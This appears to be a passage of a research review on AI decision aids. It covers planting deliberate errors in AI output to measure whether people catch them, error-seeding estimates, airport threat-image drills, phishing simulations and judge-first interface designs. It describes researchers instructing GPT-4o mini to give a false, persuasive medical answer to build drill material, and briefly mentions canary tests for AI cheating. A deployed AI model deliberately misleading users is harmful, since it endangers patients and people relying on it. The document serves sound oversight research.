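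Someone other than the person who planted an error should also confirm that it is an error. *Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in the designs of machine-learning experiments, uses a procedure that would work for other kinds of advice. A reviewer sees the original and altered designs side by side and chooses the sounder one, without knowing which is which. The reviewer then learns what the flaw was and rates it as valid, ambiguous or invalid. Two pharmacists could do the same with a planted dosing error. If they disagree about whether the dose is wrong, the investigators should not count a doctor's acceptance of it as a mistake.

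Writing errors by hand gives investigators full control, but it takes time. Hunter and colleagues say that a model can sometimes write them instead. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a hidden instruction to mislead the user with a false answer and a short, convincing explanation. They asked it which heart or lung disorder is associated with wide splitting of the second heart sound, and it chose aortic stenosis. Without the hidden instruction, it usually gave the correct answer, atrial septal defect.

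Asking the AI for a convincing explanation of a wrong answer may produce errors that are more persuasive than its ordinary ones. The AI could also pick a more dangerous mistake than the investigators intended, or accidentally give the right answer. Someone should therefore read each error before a user sees it, at least in medicine. Reusing mistakes that the same AI has made before would be more realistic, but an archive contains only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so it probably lacks the ones that are hardest to spot.

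A drill also needs cases without errors. As *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* points out, planted errors do not measure how often a reviewer objects to something that was fine. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gave participants five tasks with AI-written plans and drafts, three with synthetic errors and two without, and counted needless corrections as well as missed errors. In live work, the AI's ordinary output can supply the correct cases, as long as someone checks a sample of what users reject.

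### Running the drill and withdrawing the error

Whether to plant errors in live work depends largely on whether the software can hold a decision before it takes effect. An email to a patient can usually wait a few minutes. But a surgeon who hears wrong advice in the middle of an operation may act on it at once, so that drill belongs in a simulator. As a compromise, a hospital could slip an archived scan with a planted error into a radiologist's normal worklist, since no current patient would depend on her reading. For military operators who watch for threats, Hunter and colleagues suggest training sessions long enough to reproduce the strain of sustained attention.

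The organisation must also decide what to tell people beforehand. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, describes the usual practice in software testing, which is to plant faults without telling the testers. Hunter and colleagues likewise want users to have no warning of when a drill will happen. However, staff can know that drills take place without knowing which outputs contain planted errors. Keeping the whole programme secret has limited benefit, because the first debriefing reveals it to everyone who attends.

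Designers should have a way to withdraw planted errors before they introduce the first one. In the email example, Hunter and colleagues suggest blocking all sending during the drill, but a doctor who noticed the block might guess the reason. It would be better to let her press send, then have the system hold the message and show her the mistake and a correct draft.

Holding the email does not help if she has already acted on the draft in some other way, such as by changing a prescription or telling the patient the wrong dose over the phone. The system should therefore also reveal the error when she closes the draft or copies text out of it, and after a fixed time even if she never tries to send the message. The investigators need a record of every planted error so that they can remove the errors from the patient's file and from any data that developers will use to train later versions of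 the AI.

### Estimating how many real errors people miss

The method for estimating how many real errors go undetected comes from software testing. In 1972, Harlan Mills suggested that engineers could put known faults into a program and measure what share of them testers found. If the planted faults are representative, testers should find about the same share of the real ones.

Suppose an organisation plants 20 errors in the AI's output over a month. Its staff catch 14 of them, and they also catch 35 real errors. Their catch rate on planted errors is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, then

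real errors in total = 35 ÷ 0.70 = 50

so the staff missed about 15.

GeeksforGeeks' *Mills’ Error Seeding Model* gives the probability distribution behind this estimate. If planted and real errors are equally easy to detect, the errors that people catch are like a random draw from all the errors in the output. The chance that the draw contains exactly k planted errors is

P(k) = C(n, k) × C(N, r − k) ÷ C(N + n, r)

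where n is the number of planted errors, N is the unknown number of real ones, r is the number of errors of both kinds that people caught, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the example, n is 20, r is 49 and k is 14. This probability is highest when N is about 50.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval for 14 successes out of 20 runs from about 48% to 85%, which puts the total number of real errors between roughly 41 and 73. The staff may have missed as few as 6 or as many as 38. The real uncertainty is a little larger, because luck also affects how many real errors people catch. If the organisation had planted 100 errors and staff had caught 70, the range for the total would narrow to about 45 to 58.

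Planting more errors will not correct the estimate if they are easier to catch than the real ones. In every row of the next table, staff catch 35 real errors and 70% of the planted ones, so the estimated number of real errors missed is always 15.

| Share of real errors that staff catch | Real errors in total | Real errors missed | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% (planted errors are harder) | 40 | 5 | 15 |
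| 70% (equally hard) | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| 50% (planted errors are easier) | 70 | 35 | 15 |
| 35% (planted errors are much easier) | 100 | 65 | 15 |

Planted errors are probably too easy to catch more often than they are too hard. Investigators can plant only mistakes they think of or that someone has caught before, and the errors everyone misses are likely to be of other kinds. It is therefore safer to treat the estimate of missed errors as a minimum unless there is evidence that the planted errors are similar to the real ones.

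Estimating each kind of error separately can remove some of the bias. Suppose the 20 planted errors were ten wrong statements, of which staff caught nine, and ten omissions, of which they caught five. Suppose also that the 35 real errors they caught were 9 wrong statements and 26 omissions. The estimates are 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 wrong statements and 26 ÷ 0.5 = 52 omissions. That makes 62 real errors, of which staff missed 27 rather than 15. The single estimate was too low because omissions were more common among the real errors than among the planted ones.

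The count of real errors caught must also be accurate. A software tester can usually demonstrate a fault by making the program fail, but a doctor who rejects the AI's advice may be rejecting good advice. If 7 of the 35 supposed errors were in fact correct advice, the staff caught only 28 real ones and the estimate falls to 40.

A direct audit doesn't rely on planted errors being as hard to catch as real ones, but it takes far more work when errors are rare. If there are 15 wrong answers among 5,000 that staff accepted, an expert who rechecks a random 500 will find one or two on average. An audit can still be a useful check on the drill. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing how often reviewers overrule the AI with its measured error rate. If an audit finds that the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers overrule it in only 1%, they catch at most a fifth of its errors.

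### Objections to planting errors

Planting errors deceives the people who work with the AI, and some of them will resent it. An organisation can reduce the deception by telling staff in advance that some outputs will contain planted errors, what the drills are for, and who will see the results. Ideally it would also ask for their agreement. Only the timing has to stay secret. People may then check more carefully, so the catch rate will not reflect how they behaved before the programme started. But if the drills continue permanently, the extra care is part of normal work, and the catch rate is a fair measure of it. ICO's *Human review* lists similar "mystery shopping" exercises, in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, as one option for ensuring that their input is meaningful.

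Drills can also become a form of surveillance, especially if managers use the results to judge individuals. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends planting errors periodically and sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. Anonymity also avoids penalizing good reviewers for occasional misses. A reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors still has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten, so a rule that flags people after a single miss would eventually flag most of the good reviewers.

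A missed error can also have several explanations. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) discusses canaries, which are test items built to reveal a particular failure in an AI system. It argues that a triggered canary should count as an alarm rather than as proof of cheating, since coincidence, an ambiguous item or an unrelated bug can produce the same result. Planted errors are in effect canaries for human reviewers, so misses call for the same caution. A doctor may have missed one because a nurse interrupted her, or because she had 90 other emails to answer that day. The software could show her the error privately and report only the department's totals to her manager. The manager could then no longer send particular doctors on a course, but doctors would have less reason to hide mistakes or turn to unmonitored AI tools.

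The risk of harm to patients or clients is harder to address, because every safeguard sometimes fails. If doctors accept 30% of planted errors and the system fails to hold back one message in a hundred, three of every thousand planted errors will reach a patient. Investigators can limit the harm by planting errors with mild consequences, although doctors may check less carefully for those than for dangerous ones. Archived or invented cases are the sensible choice in high-risk work, even though the results are less realistic.

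Even errors that hurt nobody may make people less willing to use good advice. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 577 people could use an AI to generate diagrams. The researchers made it err 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and people who saw more errors used it less. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and investigators plant errors in another 2%, users see about twice as many errors as the AI makes on its own. This supports Bainbridge's old worry that operators will stop trusting a computer that is deliberately made to fail more often. At one planted error per thousand outputs, the effect should be small. At higher rates, the organisation should tell users afterwards which errors were planted and how often the AI is really wrong.

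Users may also learn to recognise the tests. Planted errors might have an unusual writing style or always arrive on Monday mornings, and colleagues can warn each other. Suppose staff learn to catch 95% of planted errors but still catch only 60% of real ones. If they catch 35 real errors, an estimate based on the 95% rate would be that they missed about 2, when they actually missed about 23. One precaution is to give someone a mixture of planted errors and real AI errors and ask which are which. If that person does better than chance, the planted errors need to be made more like the real ones.

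Managers have their own reasons to want a high catch rate, and they could raise it by choosing easier errors or by pressing staff to reject more advice, since a user who rejects everything catches every planted error. People whose performance is judged by the catch rate should therefore not choose the errors. Reusing some errors of known difficulty with new staff also helps, because a rise in the catch rate then cannot come only from an easier test. The organisation should always publish the catch rate together with the share of correct advice that staff reject.

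## Whether planted errors make people more vigilant

Planted errors can measure how often people catch mistakes, and they might also make people better at catching them. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. Suppose a hospital plants errors in AI-drafted emails for a year, and the catch rate on those errors rises from 60% to 80%. Its doctors may have become more alert, or they may only have learned what a planted error looks like. To find out, the hospital would have to compare them with similar doctors who never saw planted errors, test both groups on the AI's own mistakes, and count how often each group rejected correct advice.

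There are two main reasons to expect planted errors to make people more vigilant. They make errors more common, so people may begin to expect them. They also give users feedback, which is otherwise scarce because a user who misses a real error often never finds out.

### Why people miss rare errors

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When half of the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to a later account in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain something to find. It also affects trained radiologists and security officers, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.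 In routine mammography, prevalence is only about 0.3%.

Much of the effect seems to come from a change in response bias. People who rarely find anything lean towards answering "nothing there", so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, found this pattern in 71 professional airport screeners. Each screener took an hour-long test twice, a few weeks apart. In one test, an eighth of the X-ray images contained a gun, knife or bomb, and in the other, half did. When threats were more common, the screeners caught more of them but also stopped more harmless bags.

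The screeners knew in advance how common the threats would be, but their bias still shifted over the first part of the test and settled only after about 20 minutes. Telling staff that some of the AI's output will contain planted errors may therefore change little until they come across a few.

A similar shift could harm users of a decision aid. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 cases, and its users catch 60% of these errors and reject 3% of the correct advice. Planted errors then make the users more suspicious, so the users catch 75% of the AI's own errors. If they are no better than before at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, they must also reject more of the correct advice.

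| | Real errors caught (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Before planting errors | 12 | 29 |
| After, if errors and right answers vary equally in how suspicious they look | 15 | 71 |
| After, if errors vary more, as threats do in X-ray images | 15 | 107 |

The second row uses the usual formula for sensitivity, d′, which assumes equal variation. Buser found that this assumption does not hold for X-ray images, and the third row uses the ratio estimated from the screeners' results. In the second row, users would reject about 14 more pieces of right advice for each extra error they caught, and in the third, about 26 more. That could be a good trade at an airport, where a false alarm usually means opening a bag, but it would be a bad one in an office where every rejection meant redoing an hour of work.

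The case for planted errors would be stronger if people missed rare targets for another reason, such as mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, an occasional planted error might bring a user's attention back to the task and help her catch more errors without rejecting more correct advice.

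The effect has been hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task. For example, they made people answer more slowly, had two people search together, and added common targets, hoping people would then find more of the rare ones. The only change that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were frequent and people received feedback, but this also raised false alarms.

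The closest equivalent to a burst for a decision aid would be a short practice session at the start of a shift, with many wrong outputs and immediate correction. Adding common targets failed, so planting mostly familiar errors may fail too, since people may learn to find those and still miss the unusual ones.

Evidence from breast screening is also discouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that catch trials (test cases inserted among ordinary ones) did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. However, double screening is already a strong safeguard, so catch trials might still help someone who works alone.

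It may be possible to reduce the low-prevalence effect without planting errors. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, with about 40 adults in each, in which people picked the item that looked most like a target on every trial instead of saying whether a target was present. This greatly reduced the effect. A designer could try something similar by asking a doctor to mark the most doubtful sentence in every AI draft, so that she has something to find even when the draft is correct. It is unclear whether the strategy would work for text, where a wrong statement may look nothing like other wrong statements.

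### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have used something similar to planted errors, called threat image projection, for at least two decades. Software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners search the bag themselves rather than check an AI's advice, but in both tasks people are watching for something that almost never appears.

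Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how the system works in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. It usually inserts fictional threats into 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a weapon, she presses a button and learns immediately whether the system inserted it. If it did, she must inspect the bag again without the fictional weapon, in case there is also a real one. If it did not, staff search the bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) add in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a screener who doesn't respond within a set time sees a message that she has missed a threat.

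The second inspection is worth copying in AI drills. A doctor who catches a planted dosing error should still have to read the AI's original draft, which could contain a real mistake.

#### How many errors an individual score needs

The European Union requires extra training for screeners who catch too few of the fictional threats, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. A score used this way should be reliable, meaning that a screener would get a similar score if the airport measured her again. Reliability is 0 if the differences between people's scores are entirely due to chance and 1 if they are entirely real. A common rule of thumb is that 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, while decisions about individuals need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

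Buser and colleagues measured reliability with about 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and checked how closely the halves agreed. Reliability increased with the number of threats almost exactly as a standard formula predicts:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the old reliability and k is how many times as many threats the new score includes. On average, a score needed 125 threats to reach a reliability of 0.7. Increasing that to 214 threats makes k about 1.7, which gives a reliability of 0.8. A reliability of 0.9 took 481 threats, and in the last six months of the study it would have taken 728, more than any screener saw.

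The required number rose because the screeners' scores rose. Once the average screener caught around 90% of the fictional threats, good and excellent screeners had nearly the same score. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when this happens.

These figures make it doubtful that rare drills could be used to score individuals. The doctor in the earlier example, who handles 50 drafts a day, would need about ten years to see 125 planted errors at a rate of one per thousand. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, she would need 86 working days. The number needed for email drafts could be higher or lower, depending on how hard the errors are to spot and how much doctors differ, but one error a month is unlikely to be enough.

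#### How realistic the threats are

Screeners can sometimes tell that a threat is fictional. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the system's images. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Some had visible flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed a weapon where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag.

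The visible flaws matter less than one might expect. In a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same images. Weapons that appeared to penetrate another object were no easier to find, but weapons at an odd angle to everything around them were, perhaps because a tilted object stands out. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that screeners at the airport would miss 12.8% of fictional threats instead of 11.7% if the system never produced such angles.

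The weapon's placement mattered much more. When the researchers left out the simplest bags and trays, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. The system inserts some weapons into nearly empty trays, whereas a smuggler would probably choose a crowded bag. An investigator who plants errors in AI output could make the same mistake by putting a very plausible error in a short, simple email where any doctor would see it. Real errors may be more common in long and complicated cases, so planted ones should appear there too.

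#### Whether the system catches more real weapons

Buser and colleagues compared the screeners' scores on the fictional threats with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items past the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost one and a half times the odds of finding the item, roughly the difference between finding 79% and 85%.

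This is good evidence that the scores measure a real skill, so an airport can use them to see which screeners are better at finding weapons. But screeners caught a larger share of the fictional threats than of the items in covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of the fictional threats will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

The evidence that fictional threats improve detection is much weaker. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from better skills rather than familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so screeners could have seen many of them repeatedly. The study also did not compare these screeners with others who worked without fictional threats.

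The low-prevalence experiments give some reason to expect a benefit, but they changed prevalence much more than airports do. Buser's hour-long tests compared prevalences of 12.5% and 50%, while the airport's system inserted threats into 2.9% of bags. A few fictional threats in every hundred bags may not have the same effect as fifty.

Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter only fictional threats may come to assume that a bag is safe once they learn that the system inserted nothing. A doctor who questions a dose could likewise conclude that it is right when she sees a message that nobody planted an error there. The software should at least tell her that the draft may still be wrong.

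### Practising with an aid that fails

Another approach is to show people the aid's failures during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Some trainees only heard that the aid could fail, while others saw it give wrong diagnoses during practice. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis.

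People who had experienced failures checked more thoroughly than those who had only heard about them. But their checks were still often incomplete, and the experience did not always keep them from accepting a wrong diagnosis. The people who accepted one tended to have checked least. With only 24 participants, the experiment is better evidence that training increased checking than that it prevented mistakes.

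In *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell ran a longer experiment. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system that could find and repair faults automatically. For some trainees the automation always worked. For others it detected every fault but sometimes misdiagnosed one, and for the rest it sometimes failed to detect a fault. A week later, all of them took a three-hour test with automation that failed in both ways.

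People who had practised with automation that overlooked faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. They had presumably learned to watch for faults that the system missed, but not to doubt the diagnoses it gave. This is another reason to mix the kinds of planted error. A doctor who has practised finding omissions in AI drafts may be no better at catching false statements, and could even be worse.

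People's trust in the automation also differed depending on their training, but these differences disappeared during the test. This suggests that a bad experience in training need not put people off a good system for long, but also that any useful suspicion may fade after a few hours of using the system. An organisation that relies on failure training should probably repeat it.

### Simulated phishing as a test of being caught out

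Many companies send their employees fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords. An employee who clicks the link sees a page explaining the mistake. Reliance drills resemble these simulations, which researchers have tested on thousands of people at work.

In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Some employees who fell for a fake email were sent to a page with voluntary training material, and others were not. Those who received the training were more likely to fall for later emails, possibly because it gave them a false sense that the company was protecting them.

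The same study had a more encouraging result for reporting. Employees could press a button to report a suspicious email, and enough of them did so quickly for the company to detect new phishing campaigns. An organisation could give users of a decision aid a similar button. A doctor who noticed that the AI had confused two drugs could then report the mistake and protect her colleagues from it, even if most of them would have missed it.

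Ho, Mirian and colleagues found a small benefit from training in their 2025 study *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. They sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months, and randomly assigned the employees to different kinds of training or to none. On average, the failure rate of trained employees was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained ones.

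One reason is that in about three quarters of cases, people spent a minute or less on the training page. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for later phishing emails, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked a link to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked one about a change to the vacation policy. An organisation that ran one drill a month could easily mistake such a difference between emails for a change in vigilance.

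These trials are weaker evidence about planted errors in a decision aid than their size suggests. Employees received roughly one fake email a month and got feedback mainly when they failed, whereas the airport screeners saw an average of 345 fictional threats in six months and got feedback on every one. Recognising a phishing email also takes different knowledge from recognising a wrong diagnosis. But an occasional drill followed by a web page closely resembles a phishing test, so it is unlikely to teach people much.

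### Warnings and general lessons about AI

Training that only tells people an AI makes mistakes does not seem to be enough, though it would be much easier than showing them. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases.

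Physicians who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came from the three cases with wrong advice, the second group scored about 23 points lower on those cases.

The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it does not show that their training was useless, because every participant was trained and untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial also had no group without AI advice, so the physicians might have made some of the mistakes on those three cases without it.

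Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested short warnings directly. People played clinicians and decided whether a patient had a fictitious disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in an image of tissue. A simulated AI suggested an answer for 60 images and was wrong on ten, always when the two colours were split 40 to 60 in one direction. People then classified 25 more images without the AI, so the researchers could also see whether they had picked up its mistake.

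In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The table shows how often participants in all three experiments made the same mistake as the AI on the kind of image it always got wrong.

| Experiment and message | Errors with wrong AI advice | Errors after the AI was switched off |
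|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute's first experiment provides only weak evidence for their conclusion that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy. Students who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer mistakes than those who read nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. They did not differ significantly from students who read "80% correct", so a message about accuracy may help whichever way a designer words it.

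The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, used a more general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warning cut errors by almost half. But when Vicente and Matute repeated the comparison with 243 people, it made no reliable difference while the AI was on. People who got the warning still made the AI's mistake 32% of the time, compared with 4% for people who did the task alone. Since the task was the same, nearly all of these errors came from over-reliance.

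The warning may have had a longer-lasting benefit in the third experiment. After the researchers switched the AI off, unwarned people still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, whereas warned people did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this is only weak evidence that the warning stopped people from learning the AI's mistake.

People could know that the AI made errors and still follow them. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who used the AI said they had noticed mistakes, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, the students who had received no information estimated the error rate most accurately, yet they made the most errors. Users may therefore need help recognising which answers are wrong more than a reminder that some are. Planted errors with specific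 feedback could in principle provide the help that a general warning cannot.

### Lost trust and rejected advice

Planted errors could also make people less willing to use the AI. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives some idea of how large this effect might be. Participants watched the AI attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid money from the researchers for the chance to use it on new diagrams. Each new diagram would earn them $0.50 if the AI succeeded. The average offer was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

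A risk-neutral person who expected the AI to keep failing at the same rate would have offered up to about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. By this standard, people undervalued the AI even when it had failed only once, and further failures lowered offers too little. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted that they could do it well.

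Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because it is alarming when software gets something simple wrong. The difference was small and not statistically significant. If this also holds for decision aids, designers can choose the difficulty of planted errors mainly by what the errors are meant to measure, without worrying too much that an obvious mistake will badly damage people's trust in the AI.

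The experiment measured whether people wanted to use the AI, not whether they caught its errors. Its participants also had no reason to think that anyone had planted the failures. After a drill, users know which errors were planted and could ignore them when judging the AI. They might not, though, because a doctor who nearly sent a patient the wrong dose may remember the fright better than being told that the error was planted.

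Warnings seem less likely to make people reject good advice. In the first experiment by Vicente and Matute, students who read about the AI's errors did as well as those who didn't on images where its advice was right. But those images were so easy that people rarely got them wrong with or without a warning. A warning could more easily lead a radiologist to reject good advice when it is hard to tell whether the AI is right.

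Planting one error per thousand outputs should barely harm users' trust, but it is also unlikely to change what they expect to see. Planting errors in 10% of cases would probably make users more suspicious of all advice, right or wrong. Separate practice sessions may work better, because users can see many errors in a short time, outside their daily work. The organisation could then plant errors in real work only as often as it needs to measure the catch rate.

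## Having users decide before they see the AI's answer

Unlike planting errors, judge-first design changes a decision aid's interface, requiring users to record an answer before they see the AI's. In several experiments, designs that made people stop and think led them to accept wrong advice less often, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Whether judge-first design is worthwhile depends on how skilled the users are, how good the AI is, and what users do when the AI contradicts them.

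### The four steps

A radiologist who reads mammograms with a judge-first aid would go through each case like this:

1. The software shows her the mammogram and the patient's history, without any mark or score from the AI.
2. She chooses a BI-RADS category, and the software saves it.
3. The AI's category appears next to hers.
4. She enters a final category, which can be her own, the AI's or a third one.

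Users should give their first answer in the same form as the AI's so that they can easily see whether the two disagree. The field should start empty, because a prefilled category would anchor their answer. Users also must not learn the AI's answer early by another route. For example, if a hospital puts the scans with the highest AI risk scores at the top of a radiologist's worklist, she can guess the AI's answer before she opens the image.

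Users can give their answer as a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. Groh and colleagues, whose data *Beyond AI advice* reuses, asked people to judge whether videos were deepfakes by placing a slider between certainty that the video was fake and certainty that it was not. People then saw the AI's probability that the video was fake and could adjust the slider, which let them move part of the way towards the AI's answer.

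The saved first answers also give the organisation an unaided baseline for every case, provided that users try. A radiologist who knows she can change her answer later could enter "normal" for every scan and wait for the AI. The organisation could detect this by switching the AI off for a random sample of cases, telling her beforehand that no advice will follow, and checking whether she takes longer or does better on them.

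### Why the order could matter

Besides removing the anchor, judge-first design could make people think harder. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) draw on dual-process theory, according to which people make most decisions quickly and automatically and only occasionally switch to slow, deliberate reasoning. They argue that users form a general impression of how good the AI is and use it to decide whether to follow the AI's suggestions, rarely weighing each one on its merits. Cognitive forcing functions are meant to break this habit. Designers borrowed the idea from medicine, where examples include checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement that the doctor explicitly rule out an alternative.

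If anchoring is the main problem, the user needs to form a view before she sees the AI's answer, and a short delay will help only if she uses it to make up her mind. If lack of thought is the problem, almost any interruption might work. In their cost-benefit account, Vasconcelos and colleagues treat forcing functions as a change in costs, because forcing functions require the user to make an effort to think.

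Another possible explanation is that people anchor on their own first answer, as Schoeffer and colleagues warned. They would then reject more wrong advice without being any better at recognising it, and they would also reject more correct advice.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers. The workers saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They chose the ingredient to remove from a list of about ten, then its replacement from another list of about ten. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the questions. In the rest, it failed to identify that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

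Some workers had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a note about how confident it was. The forcing designs delayed the same suggestion and explanation:

- Decide first: the worker answered without help, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- Ask for advice: the suggestion stayed hidden unless the worker clicked a button.
- Wait: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

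The table shows the adjusted averages for the three forcing designs together.

| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient that the AI wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
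| Got both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. The forcing designs raised the 8% to 27%, a large improvement that still closed less than half of the gap.

Overall accuracy did not improve, so although people did better on the quarter of questions that the AI got wrong, they must have done worse on the rest. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% with a forcing design. A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions and a loss of about five points on the other three quarters nearly cancel out. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing reduced reliance on the AI's correct predictions as well as its incorrect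 ones. With either kind of design, people's overall accuracy was well below the 75% that the AI achieved alone.

The experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting for advice or asking for it, though it is often cited in support of judge-first design. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly on any measure. Each worker used only two of the nine designs (the researchers did not report three of the nine), so fewer than 50 people used each one, and only a large difference would have been detectable.

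### Who benefits and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design protects people from wrong advice and how much people like it, but the evidence is mixed. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the designs that showed the AI's advice immediately (2.95 against 2.64). They trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but neither difference was statistically significant. They did not find the task harder with the forcing designs.

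The stronger evidence is that, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. This correlation fits the idea that designs that protect people from the AI's errors are unpleasant to use, but it could also mean that people who distrust an AI check it more carefully, whatever the design.

The benefit also varied with need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The researchers measured it with four questions and split the workers into two halves by score. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both choices right from 2% to 11% in the half that enjoyed thinking more, and from 3% to about 6% in the other half. Only the larger increase was statistically significant. But both halves got much better at finding the ingredient to remove, improving from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, respectively. So whether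 forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking depends on the measure.

People who enjoyed thinking also had more room to improve, because they over-relied on the AI more with the immediate designs. They removed the ingredient it wrongly suggested 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, who more often made a different mistake of their own. They were also the only group that trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less. An organisation that asks for volunteers to try a judge-first design, or drops one after complaints, may therefore be giving the most weight to the opinions of the people the design helps.

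Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter interventions for people who do not enjoy thinking, since these people may benefit and did not seem to mind the interventions in the experiment. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and an employer would need a very good reason to give staff different software based on a personality questionnaire.

### Later experiments

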